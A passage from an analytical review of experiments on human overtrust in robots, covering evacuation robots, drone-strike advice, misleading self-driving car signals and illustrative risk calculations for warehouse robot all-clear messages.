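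Attending to the game did not make people slower to report errors. This is encouraging, but both groups spotted almost all the errors quickly, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a loss of oversight. Unlike a worker in an aisle, participants knew exactly where the robot might go wrong, and they had to watch those squares, on a map beside their laptop, for only one minute at a time.

In the questionnaires, the explanation had no effect on ratings of trust, although errors lowered them. But when the robot entered a forbidden square, those who knew it was supposed to avoid such squares were the most likely to say it was malfunctioning. Without the explanation, people had less reason to regard the move as a mistake. Similarly, a status report such as "I stop at every crossing" might encourage a worker to look away, but it could also help her recognize a fault if the robot drove straight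 through. Rosenthal and Carter raise the opposite possibility, that a person who hears what a robot is programmed to avoid may assume it never makes that error.

### Reasons that people can check

In these experiments, the messages or explanations mainly saved people effort. They can also be used to help people judge whether a machine is wrong. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. The researchers judged complacency largely by how often people accepted the wrong ones.

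The program gave its suggestions in three versions. The simplest only recommended a change. Another added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The most detailed also gave the time of the report that the reason was based on.

In the first of two experiments, the map showed possible events on the convoy's current route but not on the alternative. Giving a reason for the recommendation reduced complacency, probably because a supervisor can compare a reason such as "dense fog" with what she already knows, but has no such basis for judging a bare recommendation. Wright and colleagues found that the extra information in the most detailed version was ambiguous, that it encouraged complacency again, and that people's trust matched the program's reliability less closely.

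Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, report that performance fell and automation bias rose when the program disclosed more of its reasoning. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) use eye movements to suggest that people who saw no reasons did poorly probably because they were complacent, while those who saw the most did poorly probably because they were overwhelmed. These conference papers come from the same project and appear to draw on the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

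In the second experiment, the map displayed events on both routes, and giving reasons had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Supervisors may need the program's reasons less when they can see what is on the alternative route themselves. The ambiguous detail again appeared to do harm, as people decided faster and performed worse. These results suggest that a warehouse robot's explanation is most useful when the worker can't see the hazard herself but can still check the explanation against something else.

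*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) measured gaze, checks and corrections in one experiment, though with a shopping assistant rather than a robot. The 72 participants used a chat program that either recommended purchases or took actions they could undo, such as adding items to a basket. For half of the participants, the program also displayed what it was about to do and why.

When the program acted by itself, people finished about 26 seconds sooner, but they trusted it less and the odds that they would override it roughly tripled. Previews and reasons raised trust, especially when the program acted by itself. They also changed where people looked:

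| Measure | Effect of previews and reasons |
|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the chat | Up by about five percentage points, and by more when the program acted by itself |
| Delay before checking the result of an action | 0.33 seconds shorter |
| Switches of gaze between chat and controls | No clear overall effect, but fewer when the program acted by itself |
| Overrides | No detectable change |

People checked sooner and went back and forth less, and were still about as likely to correct the program. The researchers interpreted this as more efficient supervision, which seems reasonable for a shopping basket, where any error stays on the screen until someone fixes it. A worker has much less time to respond to a passing forklift. If messages on a robot's display draw her gaze, she may watch the robot closely and miss the vehicle behind it.

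This also makes gaze harder to use as a measure of trust. According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers usually take frequent looks at an automated system, its task or its results as a sign of distrust. In the shopping experiment, when the program acted by itself and displayed previews and reasons, people who looked more at the chat tended to trust it more. Without the previews, people who looked more at the chat tended to trust it less. These patterns were descriptive and not formally tested, but they suggest that reading a machine's messages and checking its work are different activities, so a study of a talking robot would need to record them separately.

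### When less watching is a loss

A robot that needs constant watching may save its supervisor very little work. Petersen and colleagues make a similar argument about cars, objecting that earlier studies treated a driver's other tasks as distractions to prevent, when the purpose of automation may be to let the driver do them. Someone who supervises five robots can't give each one her full attention. On this view, when a robot's messages let people look away safely, a fall in watching is evidence that the messages work.

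The case against watching a robot less is that a person's attention is often the only protection against hazards the robot misses. She can't watch only when the robot is about to miss one, because she doesn't know when that will be. If the robot's messages are right for months, she has less and less reason to look, and may be looking least when it fails to detect a truck.

An invented example shows how a robot can make a worker much worse at spotting hazards herself but still safer overall. Suppose that 20 hazards arise in a warehouse. Without a robot, a watchful worker misses 20% of them, so 4 go unhandled. With a robot that announces 90% of hazards, she handles all 18 that it announces. Because the robot reassures her, she misses 70% of the other 2, so 1.4 go unhandled on average.

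With a less capable robot, the result changes:

| Hazards the robot announces | Hazards left for the worker to spot | Unhandled if she stays watchful | Unhandled if she is reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 71.4% | 5.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

The break-even point is where the pair misses as many hazards as the worker did alone. If *d* is the share that the robot announces, *r* the share of the rest that the reassured worker misses, and *m* the share she missed alone, then at that point:

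(1 − *d*) × *r* = *m*, so *d* = 1 − *m* ÷ *r*

With these numbers, *d* is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. Below that, the worker would be safer without the robot. The break-even point would rise to 80% if she stopped looking (*r* = 100%) and fall to 50% if she missed only 40% of unannounced hazards.

The table supports two comparisons, and both are correct. Defenders of the 90% robot tend to point out that unhandled hazards fell from 4 to 1.4, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy the robot. Critics tend to reply that the number would have fallen to 0.4 if the worker had stayed watchful, so reassurance left one more hazard in every 20 unhandled. That comparison is the right one for deciding what the robot should say. But constant watchfulness takes time and causes fatigue, so 0.4 may not be achievable in practice.

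Reassurance can also cancel out a small technical improvement. Suppose an upgrade raises the robot's detection rate from 90% to 92%, and the worker stops looking for hazards herself. The robot now leaves 1.6 hazards unannounced and she misses all of them, whereas 1.4 hazards went unhandled before the upgrade. An upgrade to 95% would leave only one hazard unannounced, so she would be better off even if she never looked.

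These figures assume that the worker handles every hazard the robot announces, but real workers may not. If she failed to act on 15% of the 18 announced hazards, another 2.7 would go unhandled, for a total of 4.1, slightly more than with no robot.

The 70% is the hardest number to replace with a measured one. Petersen and colleagues measured how much less people looked, but their car never failed to announce a stopped vehicle, and the errors in Rosenthal and Carter's experiment were too easy to spot. To estimate *r*, an experimenter would have to let a robot run correctly for a long time, have it miss a realistic but harmless hazard, and count how many people noticed, both with and without the messages. The trial might itself restore some vigilance, because *When Interfaces “Act for You”* cites research on industrial process control in which people started checking again after being exposed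 to failures.

The risk of looking away also depends on which hazards the robot misses. If a rack hides a vehicle from both the scanner and the worker, looking away adds no risk, because she would have missed the vehicle anyway. But if the scanner's beam passes under a truck's raised forks, she could easily have seen them herself, and she could be badly hurt if the robot's message led her not to look.

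## Do people follow an unreliable robot in an emergency?

Many people follow a robot in an emergency even when they have just watched it make mistakes. In a 2016 experiment with artificial smoke in a real building, all 26 participants followed the robot. In an online simulation where a crowd ran the other way and the robot gave no message, only 12% did. These experiments tested evacuation guidance rather than safety messages at work, but in both situations people must decide whether to comply with a robot when they have little time to check it.

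### A mock fire in a real building

Researchers began with on-screen simulations. Robinette and Howard put 15 volunteers through seven virtual emergencies each, one without a robot (*Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, 2012). Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot's guidance (*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, 2017). According to CBS News, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, so the result in a real building surprised the researchers.

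Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described that result in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a conference room to complete a survey and read a magazine article. The robot guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) describes it entering the wrong room and circling twice.

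Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to a route at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway, and all 26 people followed it.

With 26 people, the true rate of following the robot could be as low as about 87%, which is still very high. But because everyone followed, the experiment couldn't detect any effect of the robot's earlier mistakes. The 13 people who had seen those mistakes may have trusted it less than the other 13 did, but still enough to follow it. Participants also had a sensible reason to follow the robot, since the smoke was in the hallway and the robot was pointing somewhere else.

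Another objection came from a reader commenting on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016). The robot was labeled an emergency guide, so people could reasonably expect it to be better at guiding them in an emergency than at finding a conference room. The reader wanted an experiment in which the robot misled people in one emergency and then guided them in another.

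The Georgia Tech researchers did not run that experiment, but they tried several other failures with 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped working and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the fire to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette gave R&D World (2016) the totals for all 42 participants, and subtracting the 26 from the main experiment leaves the results for these variants:

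| | Main experiment | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot | 26 | 11 |
| Waited with the robot | 0 | 2 |
| Left by the marked exit | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** | **16** |

Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that only errors during the emergency itself persuaded anyone not to follow the robot. This fits the commenter's argument that people judge an emergency robot by what it does in an emergency. The groups were too small to show how much the timing of the errors matters, and the difference between a group in which everyone followed and one in which most did may be due to chance.

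### What the robot tells people

In the mock fire, people chose between following a robot and using a marked exit, but real evacuations usually involve other people as well. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2019) simulated an evacuation in which a robot and a crowd went different ways. 78% of people followed the crowd and about 12% followed the robot.

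In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether the robot could persuade people to follow it by giving a reason. They recruited 240 people online, who each moved through a virtual office on a computer. The robot first led them to a meeting room in a figure of eight around some cubicles. In pilot tests, 64% of people rated this guidance as bad, so about a third of participants may not have thought the robot was unreliable.

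An emergency then began, with a countdown on the screen. Computer-controlled characters ran to the left, and the robot pointed to the right and gave one of four messages. All of them began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason:

| Reason given | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 11.9% |
| None | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
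| "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

The phrase "because I am a robot" sounds like a reason but adds no information beyond what people can already see. Nayyar and colleagues took the idea from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people complied more with requests that included an empty reason like this.

In the study by Nayyar and colleagues, neither the bare request nor the empty reason differed significantly from no message, and the two barely differed from each other. The data therefore do not establish the abstract's claim that explanations make people more likely to follow the robot even if they are uninformative. Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge the lack of significance in their conclusions. The group without a message also came from the 2019 study. That study used the same simulation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between that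 group and the four new ones, so differences in who signed up could explain part of the gap.

The evidence that a relevant reason works is stronger. In an experiment that tested both messages, significantly more people followed the robot when it said "I know the closest exit" than when it made the bare request (p = .018). This difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for the ten possible pairs of groups, but the difference between "closest exit" and no message would (p = .00035). In a second experiment with different people, 42.4% followed the robot after almost the same message, which suggests that the 44.1% in the first was not a fluke.

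That second experiment compared the short message with a 64-word version in which the robot described the emergency and explained how it used its camera to find exits. No more people followed the robot after the longer message (38.6%), and those who heard it took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. Average evacuation times in the first experiment were between 30 and 37 seconds, so this would be a serious delay. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the paper reports, because the printed t value corresponds to a p of about .05, not .004. Still, a longer message before people set off would be expected to slow them down.

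The most persuasive reason, that the robot knew of a closer exit, was false because both exits were the same distance away. Nobody could have found this out before choosing. People also lost nothing by following the robot, so the experiment is evidence of how a message changes compliance, but it can't show that people put themselves in danger.

People did not reliably report what they did. Across the four messages, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only 31% ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds, or may have wanted to give a helpful answer. A survey of warehouse workers after a drill might overestimate compliance in the same way.

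### Past a safe exit and towards the fire

Staging emergencies in real buildings is difficult and expensive, so Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues built a virtual fire and a virtual shooting in which a robot leads people away from clearly marked exits (*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2022). In December 2026, newspapers reported a large experiment of this kind from the University of California, Merced, led by Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis. Nearly three in five participants followed the robot, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

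A Korean news report, Hong's *At a Robot's Word, Three in Five Ignored the Exit* (2026), describes the set-up. The researchers made a virtual copy of their own laboratory, down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the participant's neck gave off a smoke smell, and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard the researchers' own recordings of screams and breaking glass.

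The robot took two wrong turns and admitted each one. It then announced an emergency and told participants to follow. Of the participants it directed into danger, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. Following the robot in the 2016 mock fire could have been a reasonable way to avoid the smoke, but in this study it took people closer to the danger. The robot's admissions may have reduced the effect of its mistakes, though the press accounts describe no comparison with a robot that didn't admit them.

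When the robot lost power and stopped giving directions, every participant went to safety or hid. This means people could find a safe place without help and wanted to reach one, so neither a confusing building nor people treating the scenario as a game can explain the 59%. The robot's guidance led people away from exits they would otherwise have used.

The robot's appearance also mattered. Hong reports that 69% of people followed a humanoid robot and 49% followed a non-humanoid one. *Into the Fire After a Robot*, a Russian report in Podmoskovye Segodnya, gives 69% for the humanoid and a range of 46–49% for the non-humanoid. The average of 69% and 49% is 59%, as expected for two groups of equal size. Three equal groups at 69%, 49% and 46% would average about 55%, so the 46% figure may describe only some of the participants or a different measure. In both reports, the share of people who followed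 the robot into danger was at least 20 percentage points higher for the humanoid.

People who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, and according to Podmoskovye Segodnya, liking it mattered more than how intelligent they thought it was. The researchers suggest that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to stay with a companion. Liking a robot is a poor reason to follow it, since its map can be wrong however friendly it seems.

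A robot with a humanlike manner can still lose people's trust in some settings. DT Next's *New brain study* describes a 2026 experiment in which 50 young men made decisions with Pepper, the robot model used in the quiz game. Pepper sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical ideas. These errors reduced trust whether Pepper gestured and made eye contact or stayed still, and the researchers think people took the errors more personally when the robot was animated. Nobody was in danger, and the mistakes were mostly bad manners. Either difference could explain why the results contrast with those from the fire.

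The Merced laboratory also tested the opposite instruction, with a robot that told people to stay. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, more than half of participants in the lab's virtual emergencies delayed their evacuation as a result. This may be more relevant to a warehouse, where a wrong message is more likely to keep a worker standing in the wrong place than to send her into a fire.

### Random advice on whether to fire a missile

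Holbrook's group had already found strong deference in a task that put participants in no physical danger. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people in two experiments took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally.

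A robot first told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. After they answered, it agreed or disagreed at random, each half of the time. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
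| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw after the robot disagreed | 61.9% of cases | 66.7% of cases |
| Kept the identification after the robot agreed | 98.8% of cases | 97.8% of cases |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These figures are shares of cases, not of people. UC Merced's press release, *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), instead states that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. A 67% share of cases could come from everyone giving way in about four disagreements out of six, or from two-thirds of people always giving way and the rest never doing so.

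People followed advice they disagreed with mainly when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had been 66% confident in it on average, while those who switched had been 49% confident. Switching didn't make them more confident, as their average confidence afterwards was 48%.

Holbrook and colleagues call this dramatic over-trust. Participants did over-trust the robot in the sense that its advice was worthless, but they had little chance of discovering that because they never learned which answers were right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them, and it was a weak one. If a person is right 72% of the time and a robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will disagree in about 32% of rounds, or about four in 12. The robot in the experiment disagreed in six. A robot that is right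 90% of the time would disagree at least that often with about one person in six.

In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9). It makes sense for someone who believes this to switch their answer when the robot disagrees. Their mistake was assuming that a machine built to process images was good at it, and the experiment didn't show them a track record that could have corrected that assumption. By contrast, a warehouse worker gets some evidence of a robot's reliability each time she hears "path clear" and then looks around the boxes.

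The robot's form made much less difference in the memory task than in the virtual fire. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. In the first experiment, a life-size physical robot had no more influence than the same robot on a screen.

People are warier when they think a machine lacks the relevant ability. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military ethics, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following the advice blindly. These were written comments, which may be more sceptical than people's decisions. But the contrast makes sense, because people have far less reason to defer to a robot about morality than about a picture they saw for less than a second.

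### Trust in the robot or in the experimenters?

Participants may follow a robot because they trust the people running the study. A university is unlikely to lead its students into a real fire, and a robot that belongs to the laboratory shares some of its authority. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Georgia Tech researchers considered whether people knew they were safe, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives the researchers' preferred explanation, which is close to obedience. They think people saw the robot as an authority figure under the stress of an emergency.

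Obedience to the experimenters doesn't fully explain why people followed the robot, because some followed it even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. Obedience also doesn't explain why most people in the online simulation ran with the crowd, or why 41% of those misdirected in the virtual fire and shooting went their own way. But it could explain much of the difference between studies, since an experimenter has less authority over someone at home on a computer than over a student in the building.

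Two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues offer more direct evidence. In both, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, which suggests that they deferred partly because they thought it was competent. Simple obedience would not depend on how competent the robot seemed. However, participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it as intelligent to justify having changed their answers on its advice.

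The switched-off robot in the Merced experiment shows what people did without directions, but not whether they would have followed wrong directions from any source. A better test would replace the robot with a printed sign or a recorded voice that gave the same wrong directions. If just as many people followed those directions, the result would have little to do with robots. Experimenters could also tell participants beforehand that they were free to leave by any route, and see whether fewer followed the robot.

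Even if people followed the robot largely because they trusted the experimenters, the finding would still apply to workplaces. An employer buys the robots, trains people to work around them and can discipline anyone who ignores instructions. A worker may therefore follow a robot she doubts because she assumes the company has tested it, much as a student assumes the university has.

### How real is a simulated emergency?

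People might follow a robot more readily in virtual reality than in a building because a virtual fire can't hurt them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by recreating an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of the nearby ones they knew.

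The virtual and physical versions matched closely in which exits people chose, how long they took to leave and how much they trusted the robot. Models built from the virtual data also predicted people's paths through the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. This is good evidence that a headset doesn't greatly distort this kind of behaviour. But the physical emergency was also staged, so the comparison can't show what people would do in a real fire.

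The evidence for headsets may not extend to simulations on an ordinary screen. Nayyar and colleagues write that their own past results have sometimes differed between simulated and real evacuations. Across the experiments, people followed the robot more often in the more realistic settings:

| Experiment | Setting | Alternative to following the robot | Share who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayyar and colleagues, no message | Computer screen | An equally distant exit, with a crowd running to it | 12% |
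| Nayyar and colleagues, "closest exit" | Computer screen | The same | 44% |
| UC Merced, 2026 | Virtual reality with smells, heat or recorded sounds | A safe exit or hiding place | 59% |
| *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, main experiment | Real building with artificial smoke | A marked doorway | 100% |

If people followed robots only because the danger felt unreal, the order in the table should be reversed. But the table is not a fair test of realism, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Only the online experiment had a crowd to follow, and only the Merced robot led people towards visible danger. In a real fire, workers would also have colleagues shouting and exits they use every day.

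## What happens when a robot says "safe" and is wrong?

Some people walk into danger when a machine wrongly signals that it is safe to go. In a 2020 simulator experiment, 19 of 53 people were in the road when a self-driving car drove past after signalling that it would stop. Almost nobody was in the road when the car drove past at the same speed without a signal.

False all-clears are also harder to notice than false warnings. A worker who hears "vehicle approaching" will probably stop and look, and if the aisle is empty, she learns that the robot was wrong. If she hears "path clear" and steps out without looking, she learns of a mistake only when a vehicle comes close enough to frighten or hit her.

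Apart from simulated missions with scouting robots, the closest controlled tests involve self-driving cars with external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), displays that show pedestrians when the car will yield. The message "I am stopping" only describes what the car is doing, but a person waiting to cross can easily take it to mean that crossing is safe.

### A car that signals and then drives on

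In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues used a room at the University of Leeds where projectors surround people with a virtual street. Sixty students and university employees each walked up to a single-lane road 50 times as a car came round a corner at 30 miles per hour. The experimenters told them that a pulsing white band of light on the car meant it was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not stop.

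In the first 36 trials, each person saw the light 18 times, and the car gave way every time. In trial 37, the light came on and the car kept going at full speed. Twelve normal trials followed, six of them with the light, and the light was wrong again in trial 50.

The light normally came on a second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and a second after for the other half. The researchers expected the early light to lead to more dangerous crossings, because people would get used to setting off before they could see the car slow down.

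| | Early light (28 people) | Late light (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| In the road at the first failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| In the road at the second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) |

Before the first failure, each person had also met 12 cars that drove on without a light. In those 636 encounters, someone was in the road only four times. The car moved the same way with and without the light, so the false signal is by far the most likely reason for the jump from under 1% to 36%.

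These figures leave out seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that gave no signal, behavior the researchers considered unrealistic. The results were generally the same with those seven included.

Most people stopped at the kerb first. Those who then stepped into the road did so as soon as the light came on, when the car was 38 metres away. At 30 miles per hour, it would reach them in about 2.8 seconds, and walking across the lane at an ordinary pace takes about three. Some noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Others were more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them. Kaleefathullah and colleagues counted people in the road rather than collisions, so the share who would have been injured is lower than 36%.

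Everyone could see the car throughout, so they had the information they needed to stay out of the road, and nearly two-thirds did. If stacked boxes block a worker's view, she can't compare the message with the vehicle unless she leans out first.

### Why a smaller experiment found no crossings

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz had already run a similar test with 18 people in virtual-reality headsets (*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, 2019). Each person faced an approaching car 12 times. A green walking figure on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth run. About half of them saw the green figure on a car that drove on, and the rest saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

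All nine waited, and nobody collided with the car. Only four or five people received a false all-clear, so this does not clearly contradict the Leeds result. If each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11% to 17% chance that none did.

The participants were also slow to step into the road, typically taking 9 to 16 seconds from the start of a run, including the time to walk about three metres to the crossing point. The car appeared 39 metres away and needed less than five seconds to cover that distance, so a car that wasn't going to stop would often have passed before they stepped out. Some were slow because they were afraid of walking into a real wall. A display can't mislead people who wait to see what the car does, but workers in a hurry may not wait.

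The people who saw a yellow hand on a stopping car stayed where they were, even after the car had stopped. The warning was false, but obeying it only delayed them.

Seven of the nine people visibly hesitated when the display was wrong, but only two later said that the car had not behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that the car or its display had made a mistake. If factory workers respond similarly, managers who rely on them to report false all-clears will hear about only some of these errors.

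### How long people stay cautious

In both experiments, people's trust ratings fell sharply when the display was wrong and largely recovered in the next trial. In Leeds, average trust after a failure was between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10, while risk ratings were between 7.8 and 8.9.

Behaviour changed for longer. Over the 12 trials after the first failure, both groups in Leeds stepped into the road later than before, and only five people were in the road at the second failure, compared with 19 at the first. All five came from the group used to a late light, the opposite of what Kaleefathullah and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. The late-light group had less time to do this and still benefit from the signal.

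The timing of the failures is another possible explanation. In both failure trials, the light came on at 38 metres for everyone. Given the car's speed and braking, the early-light group normally saw it at about 46 or 56 metres, and the late-light group at about 21 or 31. The false signal was therefore unusually late for the first group and unusually early for the second. After being fooled once, people in the early-light group may have recognized a late signal as suspicious, a clue that a real fault might not provide.

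Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) also found that trust fell only temporarily after a single malfunction, in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*. They concluded that people keep revising their trust in a display as they gain experience with it.

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) found that repeated malfunctions lowered trust below its starting point. Thirty-six people watched videos of a car crossing a car park at 15 kilometres per hour. Their average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 out of 7 after 18 correct trials, then fell to 4.04 after 18 more trials in which the display was wrong six times. People aged 65 or over gave higher trust ratings than the younger group throughout, and their ratings of the display's usefulness fell less after the malfunctions.

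Participants in that study imagined crossing an empty parking space, and the analysis covered only their ratings, so it can't show how people behave after a false all-clear. When the display wrongly indicated that the car would yield, the car drove straight past the space without endangering anyone in it. The dangerous malfunction was a missing message. The car turned into the space while its light indicated only that it was driving itself. Hensch and colleagues think this malfunction may explain most of the drop in trust.

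### When the message is true but misleads

A display can work correctly and still lead someone into danger. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal because it is stopping for another pedestrian, or for something further down the road. Someone who thinks the signal is meant for them could step out too early. A worker could do the same if she thinks a robot's signal that its own path is clear means that hers is too.

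Streets with several lanes make this worse, because a car that yields in one lane can't control traffic in the next. Holländer and colleagues note that some people read a car's display as an instruction to cross, while others read it as a sign of what the car is about to do. Anyone who reads it as an instruction could walk in front of a car in the next lane. This favours having a warehouse robot say "I am stopping" rather than "you can cross", because its sensors and brakes provide much better evidence for the first claim.

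*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) considers cars that coordinate their displays. It suggests enlarging the crosswalk that a car projects onto the road so that it covers both lanes, which may make clear how much of the road the message applies to. The larger projection would be safe only if the cars in both lanes had coordinated to stop.

### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

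People may also disregard what they remember when a robot contradicts it. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 online participants watched a video of Furhat, a talking robot head, working as a family healthcare assistant. The robot told a fictional user that it was 4 pm and time to take their medication, but the user remembered that it was due at 5 pm. Participants imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do.

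Overall, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. The other ten gave a different answer or said they would not take the medication. In half of the videos, the robot was more transparent and described its records when the user questioned the time, including a change involving an iPad and a family sharing account. Among people who chose one of the two times, 61 of the 83 who saw the less transparent robot (73%) chose its time, compared with 52 of the 83 who saw the more transparent one (63%).

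The difference was not statistically significant (p = .183), but that is weak evidence that transparency has no effect, because the results are compatible with anything from a rise of about three percentage points to a fall of about 25. Transparency did change how people explained the conflict. Half of those who saw the less transparent robot blamed the user, most often for misremembering, compared with 22% of those who saw the more transparent one. The share who thought someone else had changed the robot's information was 5% with the less transparent robot and 35% with the more transparent one.

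People's explanations were closely related to their choices:

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Number of people | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake by the user | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| A problem with the robot | 35 | 46% |
| A change made by someone else | 35 | 34% |

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as over-trust, particularly because 28 of the 70 people in the last two rows followed the robot despite suspecting its information. But the video never established which time was correct. A written schedule is often more reliable than memory, and participants were judging a stranger's memory, so they may have doubted the user more than they trusted the robot. Taking medication an hour early or late may also have seemed harmless, whereas a wrong "path clear" can cause an injury within seconds.

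### How much an all-clear is worth

The danger of an all-clear depends on how often hazards occur, as well as on the accuracy of the robot. In this invented example, a hazard is present in 2% of the moments when a worker wants to cross an aisle. The robot detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of the moments without one. Over 10,000 crossings, its messages would be distributed as follows:

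| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| All-clear | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| **Total** | **200** | **9,800** | **10,000** |

After a warning, the chance of a hazard is 180 ÷ 670, or about 27%. After an all-clear, it is 20 ÷ 9,330, or about 0.2%. The all-clear is therefore informative, since it reduces the risk from 2% to roughly a tenth of that. The same calculation works for any robot. If *p* is the share of moments with a hazard, *d* the share of hazards detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

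Risk after an all-clear = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The 0.2% applies only while the robot works as it did when someone measured its accuracy. Dirt on the scanner or a stack of pallets in front of it can reduce detection without changing the wording of the message:

| Situation | Missed hazards | All-clears | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 20 | 9,330 | 0.2% |
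| A dirty sensor detects only half of the hazards | 100 | 9,410 | 1.1% |
| A blocked sensor detects nothing, so the robot always gives an all-clear | 200 | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| The same blocked sensor at a busy crossing, with a hazard in 10% of moments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% |

With the sensor fully blocked, "path clear" provides no information, and the risk is the same as if the robot had said nothing. But if the message persuades the worker not to look, she is worse off than with a silent robot. The last row matters because blockages and hazards may occur together. A busy loading area, for example, is likely to have more stacked pallets and more forklifts.

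The robot was never built to detect some kinds of hazard. Suppose a quarter of the 200 hazards are loads hanging overhead, and the robot's scanner sweeps only at ankle height. The robot misses all 50 of these and 10% of the other 150, or 65 in total. The risk after an all-clear rises to about 0.7%, more than three times the original figure. If the manufacturer tested the robot only on hazards at floor level, it would still have detected 90% of them. Whenever a load is hanging overhead, the robot gives an all-clear unless something else triggers a warning.

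Repeating the message helps if the robot's mistakes are random and independent. Two all-clears in a row then reduce the risk from 0.2% to about 0.02%. But a robot with a blocked sensor can make the same mistake every time, so hearing "path clear" ten times is no more reassuring than hearing it once.

A worker would also need a lot of experience to make her own estimate of the risk. In normal operation, about one all-clear in 467 is false. If she checked only one in ten, she would hear more than 4,600 on average for each error she had a chance to see. The people in Leeds heard nothing and saw 18 correct signals before the first failure, and that was enough for 36% of them to end up in the road.

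### From the roadside to the warehouse

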